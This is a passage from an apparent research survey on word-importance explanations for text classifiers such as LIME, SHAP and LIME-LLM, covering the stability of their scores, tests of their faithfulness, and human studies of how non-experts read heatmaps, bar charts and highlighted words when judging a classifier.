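If "submit" and "upload" nearly always occur together in the training questions, a classifier can rely on either word. One round of training may produce a classifier that relies more on "submit", and the next may produce an equally good one that relies more on "upload". Faithful rankings for these two classifiers would put different words first, so keeping the ranking stable means either getting one classifier wrong or ranking the words as tied.

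The order of two interchangeable features can reverse in up to half of all retrainings. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They cut reversals to below 1% by training at least 25 models and averaging the scores, but this method shows some features as tied. At the speed of Jill Watson's perceptron, training 25 models one after another would take at least two and a half minutes. The proof concerns importance across a whole dataset, not in one text. But in either case, if two related words swap places after a correction, the teacher shouldn't assume that the correction caused it.

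### Sentences unlike anything in training

LIME deletes about half the words from a typical copy. eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a software library that includes LIME, shows one such copy of a message about kidney stones, which begins "As my kidney , isn' any can". LIME trains the surrogate on thousands of these fragments, but the classifier was trained on complete messages, so its output for a fragment like this may reveal little about how it treats complete ones.

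The problem is worst when the label depends on how the words fit together. A classifier that checks whether sentences are grammatical will reject almost any sentence that is missing half its words, no matter which half, so the copies carry little information about the original mistake.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence that replacing a word measures its importance better than deleting it. The method it tested replaces one word at a time with BERT's suggestions and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by how likely BERT thinks each suggestion is. This gives low scores to words that BERT can easily predict, even if they matter to the classifier. In a review that called a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98 in its own place, so nearly all of the average came from the unchanged sentence and "stepping" scored close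 to zero. The score stayed close to zero after the researchers randomised the classifier's final weights, which shows that it reflected BERT's predictions and not the classifier. In a teaching interface, the method would give low scores to words in a subject's set phrases, such as "turn in", although the classifier may rely on those phrases most.

Replacing words worked better within LIME, where many words change at once. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies, LIME's explanations consistently improved on tests that retrain the classifier without the important words, but they matched the words that people had highlighted no better than before.

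### Rewriting with a language model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the copies. For each copy, the software selects which words to keep. The language model must leave those words unchanged and fill the gaps so that the sentence is fluent. It fills half of the copies with words meant to preserve the classifier's label and the other half with words meant to change it. The classifier then labels the copies, and a surrogate learns from the results, as in LIME.

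The method uses only 20 copies, which the language model writes in response to a single prompt. The closeness weight combines the number of shared words with a measure of similarity in meaning. Mihaila and colleagues tested it on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three tasks, by checking whether the words that people had marked as reasons for the label scored higher than the other words. In this table, 1 is a perfect match and random scores would get 0.5:

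| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LIME-LLM with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| LIME-LLM with GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| LIME-LLM with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Fluent copies clearly outperformed LIME on all three tasks, though none of the scores is high. LIME scored below 0.5 on the last two tasks. Pure noise would score 0.5, so noise from broken sentences doesn't fully explain these results, and something must also have made LIME rank the marked words systematically low.

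These results measure agreement with people's reasons, which is a test of plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as evidence of greater faithfulness. The experiment used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the basis for its label is most likely to resemble a person's reasons. This left out the texts it had labelled wrongly, for which a teacher most needs an explanation.

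The table also shows that the explanation depends on which language model writes the copies. On film reviews, switching from Claude to GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.58 with the same classifier and texts. The language model's habits can also affect the explanation in other ways. The software is more likely to remove words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the prompt forbids synonyms for them when the aim is to change the label. This makes it easier to find the words a person would expect, and perhaps harder to notice when the classifier relies on something odd. If a classifier has learned to associate "assignment" with submission, a language model that doesn't treat the word as important may seldom replace it in a way that reveals the association.

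Language models may also refuse to write some of the copies. An earlier method, which let the model paraphrase the text freely, failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because of safety filters. Someone teaching a classifier to moderate comments would often have this problem.

### Testing whether the scores are faithful

One way to test LIME is to use it on a classifier whose important words are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and linear classifiers on book and DVD reviews so that each used at most ten words to classify any one review. LIME's lists of ten words included more than 90% of the words the classifiers used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews. A method that removed the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changed did much worse on the decision trees, because removing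 one word often had no effect on the prediction.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the words a simple classifier uses. It doesn't test whether the scores have the right size or sign, and a neural network may combine words in ways that these classifiers can't.

For other classifiers, a common test is to delete the top-ranked words and see whether the prediction changes. The classifier in the eli5 tutorial was 99.5% confident that the message about kidney stones was about medicine. Deleting six highlighted words, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", lowered its probability for medicine to 37.6% and made "Christianity" the most likely label at 41.4%. A teacher could run this check with a single query. It confirms that the words mattered as a group, but not that each one did or that the list is complete.

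Deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion. Pham and colleagues found that, on film reviews, single deletion beat BERT replacement when the test deleted the important words, but lost when the test replaced them with BERT's suggestions. Retraining the classifier on texts without the important words avoids testing it on unfamiliar fragments, but the retrained classifier is not the one the scores were meant to explain. Randomising the classifier's weights is another useful check, because if the scores barely change, they can't depend much on what the classifier has learned.

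Software can also test the surrogate on new altered copies. In the kidney stone example, the surrogate predicted the same label as the classifier on 98.6% of them, with copies closer to the original counting more. The tutorial then uses an artificial classifier that checks whether the message contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME identified "medication" but could not represent the length, and agreement fell to 79%. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind, and a teaching interface could use it to hide the word scores when agreement is low.

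A good fit doesn't prove that the explanation is right. The tutorial's next classifier uses groups of four or five characters instead of whole words. The surrogate still agreed with it on 92% of the copies and gave a sensible-looking list of words, but the list didn't match the known true explanation. The copies were altered only by removing whole words, so comparing them couldn't show that the classifier used parts of words. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research in which harmless-looking LIME and SHAP scores hid a model's bias.

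### What the impossibility results rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a person can use importance scores to predict what a model will do when one feature changes. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It is linear if, for a model that only adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends on its own effect alone.

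For any such method, they proved that a feature can have the same score in two models even though, near the example, raising the feature increases one model's output and lowers the other's. In the proof, they keep a model's behaviour near the example fixed and change it further away, near the baseline, until the score has whatever value they want. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which of the two models they have, so no way of reading the score can be guaranteed to beat random guessing.

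The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't mean SHAP is always wrong. The theorem applies when the model is flexible enough to behave in both ways, as most neural networks are, and the person knows nothing else about the model. For linear models, most methods give the right answer. The theorem also assumes features that can take many values, such as income, so it doesn't apply directly to words that are only present or absent. But the "not bad" example shows that a Shapley value of zero can mislead for such words too.

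To see whether the problem occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five sets of tables and three sets of images, but not on text. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

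*Sum-of-Parts* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. It proves that scoring each feature separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. But it also proves that scores for groups of features can succeed, which is another reason to let teachers select phrases.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding specifically what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. This can take many queries when features have many possible values. One of their examples needs about 20,000 to check ten features reliably. Testing a word often takes far fewer. A teacher who suspects that the classifier labels every question containing "assignment" as submission can take 20 of these questions, replace the word with "exam" or "quiz" where the sentence still makes sense, and see how many labels change. This takes a few dozen queries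 and tests the suspicion directly, without a surrogate model.

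## How people without machine-learning training read highlighted words

A teacher can misread a word score even when it describes the classifier correctly. Most interfaces show the scores as a heatmap, where words that mattered more have a deeper background colour. The alternative is a bar chart with one bar per word.

Suppose a classifier gives "How do I turn in an assignment?" a 0.70 probability of being about submission. Each word's score below is the drop in that probability when the software deletes the word, and each block of a bar stands for 0.05.

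| Word | Score | Heatmap background | Bar against submission | Bar for submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn | 0.40 | dark red | | ████████ |
| in | 0.20 | medium red | | ████ |
| assignment | −0.25 | medium blue | █████ | |
| How, do, I, an | 0.01 or less | white or nearly white | | |

Both displays use the same numbers. In the heatmap, the patch of colour for "assignment" is two and a half times as wide as the one for "turn" because the word has ten letters instead of four, even though "turn" has the larger effect. In the bar chart, a bar's size depends only on the score. The heatmap's advantage is that it keeps the words in their sentence.

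### What changed the ratings besides the colour

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read heatmaps of word importance. They recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk and showed each 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words in shades of red. They told participants that redder words had more influence on a model that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated how important one word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

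The researchers gave every word a random score, rather than one produced by a model, and drew new scores for each participant. The scores covered the full range of shades, including combinations that look absurd, such as a dark red full stop, because a real model's reasoning may not make sense either. Random scoring also made a word's colour unrelated to its length or meaning, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. They also allowed for people who gave high or low ratings to everything.

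Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so participants had understood that it showed a word's importance. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and so did words with darker neighbours, which suggests that people compared the shades with one another instead of with a fixed scale. One participant gave a word a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. Ratings also rose gradually during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.

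Words with strong positive or negative meanings got higher ratings whatever their colour. Participants seem to have partly rated how important a word would be to them, which is easier than judging its importance to the classifier. One participant saw no reason for a full stop to matter and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This is the most troubling result for teaching, because a teacher who dismisses a highlighted word as irrelevant may miss the kind of fault the display could reveal.

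The study doesn't show how often such influences would make someone misjudge which of two words is more important. Colour mattered much more than anything else, so a teacher is unlikely to make this mistake with a dark word and a nearly white one, but it is more likely with similar shades.

### German sentences and real scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in sentences that a model was supposedly checking for factual accuracy. Word length, sentence length and position in the session affected the ratings again, but the rise during the session levelled off about halfway through. The darkness of the other words no longer had a clear effect. Capitalised words, numbers and expressions of time such as "today" got higher ratings. The researchers suggest that times and numbers matter more when people judge facts, which fits the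 idea that they mix their own reasoning with the model's.

A third study, with 60 new participants and 9,000 ratings, used real scores from integrated gradients, a method that uses a neural network's internal workings. With the ordinary heatmap, the ratings were affected by the word's length, how common it was and how dark the other words were. Sentence length, position in the session and sentiment had no significant effect, but only a third of the ratings were for the ordinary heatmap, so small effects were harder to detect than in the first study. Word length was the only factor that distorted ratings in all three studies.

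### The influence of neighbouring words

A heatmap colours "New" and "York" separately, although people read them as one name. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a model described as checking facts. Sixty-four people saw random importance scores, and 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

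Word length, position in the session and grammatical role affected the ratings in both groups, as they had in at least one of the earlier studies. Sentence length had no effect in either group. Jacovi and colleagues also report an effect of capitalisation in both groups, but their detailed results show it only for random scores.

With random scores, a word of medium colour seemed more important if the word before it was darker and the two formed a phrase. A dark "New", for example, would make "York" look more important than its own colour suggests. A dark but unrelated neighbour made the word seem less important. With SHAP scores, the clear effect came from the following word in a phrase, which could make a word seem either more or less important. Neighbouring colours are therefore hard to correct for, because a designer can expect them to matter but can't reliably predict how. Giving a phrase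 such as "turn in" a single score and colour would avoid the problem within that phrase.

### Bars and corrected colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two fixes. Each participant saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heatmap, 50 as a heatmap with corrected colours and 50 as a bar chart. In the bar chart, every word had the same amount of space for its bar, with the bottom marking a score of 0 and the top a score of 1.

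The bars eliminated the effect of word length. They also lowered ratings overall, which is harmless if the teacher only compares words within one display. The researchers expected the fixed scale to stop people from judging each word against the others, but a word's rank in its sentence still affected its rating.

The colour correction used the first study's results to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker. Ratings then stayed steady during the session, but the drift with the ordinary heatmap was not significant in this study, which weakens the evidence that the correction prevents drift. Word length still distorted the ratings just as much, though in a different pattern. Two words with the same score can also have different colours after correction, so a teacher can no longer read the score from the colour.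 Bars are a simpler fix with better evidence.

People may prefer background colour to bars for marking important words. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. The abstracts appeared as plain text or with important words marked by background colour, text brightness or a bar under each word. The experts rated the highlighting's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and for systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Bars also scored higher for effort and frustration on a workload questionnaire. The experts found the model's confidence much more useful than the highlighting, with average ratings above 4.

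These ratings measure what the experts found helpful, not how accurately they read the scores. Carvallo and colleagues studied only five people and showed them attention weights, which may not reflect what the classifier relied on. The abstracts were also much longer than Schuff and colleagues' sentences, and a bar under every word may be more distracting in a long text. A teaching interface could colour the text by default and show a separate bar chart when the teacher wants to compare words closely.

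### Charts with unreadable labels

The standard SHAP and LIME charts are unreadable in some languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined these charts in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew. The scores were valid, but the plotting software drew the letters in the wrong order, as if "assignment" were printed as "tnemngissa". In the three languages that use Arabic script, the software also failed to join letters that should connect.

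To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. The character error rate is the number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to recover the original word, divided by the word's length, so 0 is perfect. It ranged from 0.82 for Arabic to 0.98 for Urdu. The test did not include human readers. A Hebrew speaker might decode a reversed word that the software got almost entirely wrong, but a teacher shouldn't have to do this for every label.

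A common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before drawing them, fixed the other three languages but left Urdu with an error rate of 0.998. In June 2026, a new version of the plotting library Matplotlib fixed Arabic and Persian labels but reversed the text in programs that still used the workaround. Zia and Malik's software reduced the error rate to 0.01 for Arabic and 0.36 for Urdu. The text-recognition software made about as many errors on large, correctly drawn Urdu words, so it probably caused most of the remaining errors. The charts still run from left to right, and the labels are now images, which screen readers can't read aloud. Anyone building a teaching interface in these languages should have a native reader check the charts after every software update.

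### Conclusions that the scores do not support

A teacher can read every bar accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. These are some possible readings of the opening example:

| Reading | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting "turn" from this question lowers the probability of submission by 0.40 | Yes | The software computed the score this way |
| Deleting "turn" has a larger effect than deleting "in" | Yes | Both scores are for the same question and label |
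| "Turn" always matters to the classifier | No | The score is for one question, and "Whose turn is it to present?" may give another |
| "Turn" is good evidence that a student is asking about submission | No | The score describes the classifier, and the classifier may be wrong about students |
| Adding "turn" to another question would raise the probability by 0.40 | No | The effect depends on the other words |
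| The classifier doesn't use words without a bar | No | Another word may make them redundant in this question |

Even the supported readings apply only to scores from single deletions, not to LIME or SHAP scores.

Researchers make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists claims in published papers that such scores don't support, including that one feature matters more than another to the thing being studied. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how business researchers draw conclusions about a feature's effect on the real outcome from its effect on a model's prediction. Teachers who know the subject are partly protected from this mistake, because they can judge for themselves whether a word is good evidence. Subject knowledge helps less in judging whether a word always matters to the classifier, because that requires testing other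 texts.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how people without machine learning training reach unsupported conclusions. They interviewed nine people about charts explaining a model's decisions on credit card limits. One was a SHAP bar chart of how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered the score. Participants read the bars correctly, but four of the nine also used them to infer how changing a fact would affect the score. One reasoned that three facts had counted against the applicant, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart doesn't show this, because a value can also count against someone for being too high.

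Showing more charts didn't reliably correct such mistakes. Participants often kept relying on the chart they found most intuitive and took it as confirmation when the other charts seemed consistent with it. A teaching interface that shows confidence, ranked predictions and word scores together could have the same problem.

Xuan and colleagues then tested a chatbot that corrects these conclusions. It compares each question with a written description of what the current chart can and can't show. If the chart can't answer the question, the chatbot explains why and offers a chart that can. Of 316 online participants, 158 saw the SHAP chart, in three groups of 51 to 54 people. One group had only the chart and a short note on its meaning. Another had a chatbot that explained the chart's limits but offered no other chart, and the third had the full chatbot. Everyone then answered questions about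 new applicants without the chatbot, and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Help during practice | Correct when the chart held the answer | Correctly chose "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note only | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that explained limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also offered another chart | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Without the chatbot, people failed to recognise an unanswerable question more than two-thirds of the time, so a short note on what a chart means is not enough. The chatbot groups had practised on questions the chart couldn't answer, which may have made them more willing to choose "cannot tell". But they also did better on questions the chart could answer, so they weren't choosing "cannot tell" every time.

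The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the chart to understand, so participants' ratings alone would not have shown this improvement. The experiment used tables of facts rather than text, but one of its questions was whether the most important factor for one applicant was the most important for everyone. A teacher makes a similar mistake by assuming that a word highlighted in one question matters in every question. To counter this, an interface could show the word's score in several other questions.

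### Added sentences and conversations

Describing the chart in words can also help. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) had GPT-4o explain SHAP charts for a model that predicts liver disease. Five laypeople rated how well they understood the charts on five-point scales. Their average was 1.55 for the charts alone, 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text that used background information about the task and the features. Two doctors averaged 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. The laypeople felt they understood more, but the study did not test their understanding.

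The added text can also encourage unsupported conclusions. In one published example, GPT-4o wrote that a blood measurement pointed towards liver disease because low levels can indicate liver problems. The chart shows only the size and direction of the measurement's effect, so the reason came from GPT-4o's medical knowledge and may be unrelated to why the model used the measurement. Similar text about a text classifier could give a sensible reason for a word's importance when the classifier uses the word for a bad reason. It would be safer to limit the text to what the software measured, such as "Without 'turn', the probability of submission falls from 0.70 to 0.30."

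Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, measured both actual and reported understanding. They randomly divided 60 people with no research experience in explainable AI into three groups of 20. One group discussed explanations of image classifiers with a chatbot trained for the purpose, another with an ordinary chatbot, and the third reread the material alone for 15 minutes. As a test, participants looked at explanations from three classifiers that had given identical answers for five images, and chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new ones. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. These are averages over four explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP:

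| Group | Correct choices, before and after | Reported understanding out of 7, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | 45%, 47% | 4.2, 4.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46%, 54% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Trained chatbot | 46%, 67% | 3.9, 5.2 |

The trained chatbot improved both measures, so these participants were right to feel they understood more. But they still chose the wrong classifier a third of the time. Only five people in each group used each explanation method, too few to compare the methods reliably. Raters judged about one in six of the trained chatbot's sampled answers to be factually wrong.

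Participants could succeed in this test by choosing the explanation that looked most sensible, because Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. A teacher also needs to recognise when a classifier gives the right answer for a bad reason, or a wrong answer based on words that look sensible.

Satisfaction with an explanation is a weak guide to understanding it. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanation charts in DashAI, a program for building classifiers from tables without writing code. Sixteen of the 20 participants produced and analysed a SHAP chart. The ten novices tended to rate the explanations more highly than the ten machine learning experts, who were more critical of missing detail, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Beginners may be satisfied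 because they don't know what a chart leaves out. To check whether a teacher understands the word scores, a designer could ask them to predict what the classifier will do when a highlighted word changes, and then run the changed text.

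## Judging the classifier from what is shown

A teacher who reads the displays correctly still has to judge from them whether a particular prediction is right, whether the classifier is ready for use, and whether it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use. In experiments, highlighted words have helped people find shortcuts, but highlights and other explanations have often done little to help them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

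### Finding a shortcut

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online discussion group posts about Christianity from those about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

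The researchers then removed many of the misleading words from the training data by hand and retrained the classifier. The retrained version scored lower than the original on the held-back messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores on the held-back messages would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side. Each person looked at six messages, with up to six important words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment used 100 people for each combination of explanation method and way of selecting messages. People were good at identifying the better classifier in every combination, and did better with LIME than with a method that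 removes the most influential words one at a time.

They also did much better when software chose the six messages to show as many influential words as possible. For each word j, the software computes

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME score in message i. A word that scores 0.2 in 50 messages gets a value of 3.2, while one that scores 0.4 in a single message gets 0.6. The software first picks the message whose explanation contains the highest total value, then repeatedly adds the message that contributes the most value from words not yet shown. A teacher who looks at only a few explanations is therefore more likely to see a word like "Posting", which affects many messages.

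Raw examples are a poor substitute for explanations of a classifier's predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people looked at many mistakes on the same collection of messages without noticing the classifier's serious problems. Many researchers had also published classifiers with these faults without realising it.

The choice experiment made the fault fairly easy to find because people could compare the flawed classifier with a better one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) distinguishes this kind of test from one where people see only a flawed model and decide whether to trust it. Teachers are usually in the second situation because they have only one classifier.

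Ribeiro and colleagues tested that situation with photographs of wolves and huskies, dogs that look much like wolves. They trained a classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the other two labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

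| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible factor | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations showed which parts of each photo had mattered most. They made the problem much clearer to the students, although nearly half had already thought of snow. Some of the change may have come from seeing the photos a second time, since no comparison group did so without explanations. All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning, because the researchers thought the task required some familiarity with misleading correlations. Few teachers of a text classifier will have that background.

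### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise as a shortcut once a display highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

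To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they took images it had assigned to other classes, added the tag, stripes or blur, and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They called a model flawed if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did. A teacher can run a similar check on text by adding a suspicious word to questions of other types and counting how many labels change.

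About 200 people then judged dog-breed models and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. The table shows the median ratings:

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
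| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People given neither a warning nor an explanation rated the flawed model as highly as the sound one. Explanations lowered the flawed model's rating to 3, which suggests doubt but not rejection. The only people who clearly rejected it had been warned and had seen concept scores. A concept score measures how much a class depends on something the user names, such as stripes, so someone has to suspect that stripes matter before they can check.

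These results come from images, and the methods didn't include LIME or SHAP. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before, so inexperience alone doesn't explain why they failed to reject the flawed models. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar test on text by Bastings and colleagues, which measured the explanation methods themselves and found that how well they worked depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

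In the image tests, how well the highlights matched a shortcut also depended on the type of shortcut. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, highlights for the flawed hand X-ray models scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the position of the hospital tag, but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. A suspicious word in a text is more like the tag because software can highlight it, while the length of a message is more like the blur because no single word represents it.

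Highlights can also suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use. When Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to images and gave them to models that didn't rely on it, the highlights matched the tag's position with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A teacher who sees a suspicious word highlighted should therefore test whether the classifier uses that word before trying to correct the classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this task. But a high score would only mean that an explanation contains the necessary information, and a person might still overlook it.

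Teachers can spot a shortcut word from word scores only in a text that contains it. If the word makes the classifier very confident, uncertainty sampling will seldom select such texts, so a teacher may label hundreds of questions and rarely see the word highlighted. Looking at explanations for some confident predictions as well would help.

Software can also search for shortcuts without waiting for the teacher to become suspicious. *UNMASK* (2026) tests each candidate cue on texts where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one associated with it. If the classifier relies on the cue, it will still choose that label unusually often. *UNMASK* compares this rate with the rate for texts that lack the cue, using a standard test for two proportions:

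z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates with and without the cue, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts, and r is the rate for all the texts together. Suppose a teacher has 40 questions that contain "assignment" but aren't about submission, and the classifier labels 14 of them (35%) as submission. It also labels as submission 10 (5%) of 200 questions that don't contain the word and aren't about submission. This gives z = 5.8, so the difference between the rates is far larger than chance would explain.

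Questions with "assignment" may be harder for some other reason, so a high z doesn't prove that the word itself is the cause. *UNMASK* uses this test only to decide which cues to examine further with altered texts. The test also needs labelled examples that contradict the shortcut, and a teacher whose questions about assignments have all been about submission will have none.

### Deciding whether a prediction is right

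Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested displays much like those in a teaching interface. They had people play Quizbowl, a trivia game in which questions appear one word at a time and the clues get easier. Players can answer at any point. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong answer before the question ends loses five, so players have to decide when they are sure enough to answer.

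Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses after every four words. The interface could show its ten best guesses with their scores, highlight the important words in the question, or show passages from similar texts in its training data as evidence. The researchers varied which of these displays appeared, giving eight combinations. The scores measured relevance and were not probabilities, but a large gap between the top two usually meant the computer's guess was strong.

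The analysis covered 30 experts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices, who answered 600. Novices waited much longer than experts before answering when they had no display, but with displays they answered at about the same point as experts and were less accurate. The displays helped novices get some questions right earlier, but also led them to accept misleading guesses that experts ignored.

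Of the single displays, highlights helped experts most and evidence helped novices most. Seeing both together helped experts further, but not novices. Novices who saw evidence with the ranked guesses did worse than the separate effects of the two displays would suggest. Feng and Boyd-Graber think the extra information may have overloaded novices, who had to read it while the question was still appearing.

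One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. The evidence mentioned Thoreau, the tax and the Mexican-American War, and three experts who saw it correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the evidence answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared. In another case, three experts rejected the computer's correct guess, Copernicus. The evidence supported the guess but included a confusing remark that the preface to his book "was not actually by him".

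The computer used a simple search method, so the highlights and evidence came directly from how it found its answers. The novices' difficulties therefore can't be due to explanations that misrepresented how the computer worked. But the experts competed against one another while the novices played alone, so knowledge may not be the only reason the two groups differed.

In many other experiments, explanations helped people little more than the prediction alone. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) divided 300 crowdworkers into six groups of 50. Three groups predicted people's incomes and three predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For each task, one group worked without a model, one saw a model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with a rule that explained it. Each rule listed a few facts about the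 person that kept the prediction the same even if the other facts changed.

People judged incomes more accurately when they saw the prediction, but not reoffending, and adding the rule made no significant difference to either. They followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could sometimes spot mistakes, but the rules didn't make them better at it. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the model they worked with. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment with confidence and bar charts also produced no gain in accuracy.

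Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation by showing them one after the other. They asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw a model's answer, and then saw either a written explanation from a language model or a heatmap. Another model's software made the heatmap by covering parts of the picture in turn, much as single deletion removes words.

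| | Alone | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the model's answer made people more accurate, while seeing the explanation only made them more confident. Highlighted words may likewise make a teacher feel surer without making them more likely to be right. When the model's answer differed from their own, people switched to it 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their answer, but only 36% of the time if they had been most confident.

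Cohen and colleagues then tested 100 other students in five groups of 20. The model was right on six of the ten puzzles, so a student who always copied it would have scored 60%. Students working alone scored 24.6%, and the groups that saw predictions scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether or not they also saw explanations or probabilities.

When the model was wrong, students who saw its probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw written explanations. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also calculated that accepting the model's answer whenever the gap between its top two probabilities was large enough, and using the student's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%. They calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so it still needs to be tested on a new group.

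### When the prediction influences the label

Showing a prediction can also change the label a teacher gives. Psychologists call this anchoring: an answer people have just seen pulls their judgement towards it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 people who labelled passages from community conversations, some about vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each passage, either without help or after seeing suggestions from a language model. In one version, the suggested labels were already highlighted on the screen.

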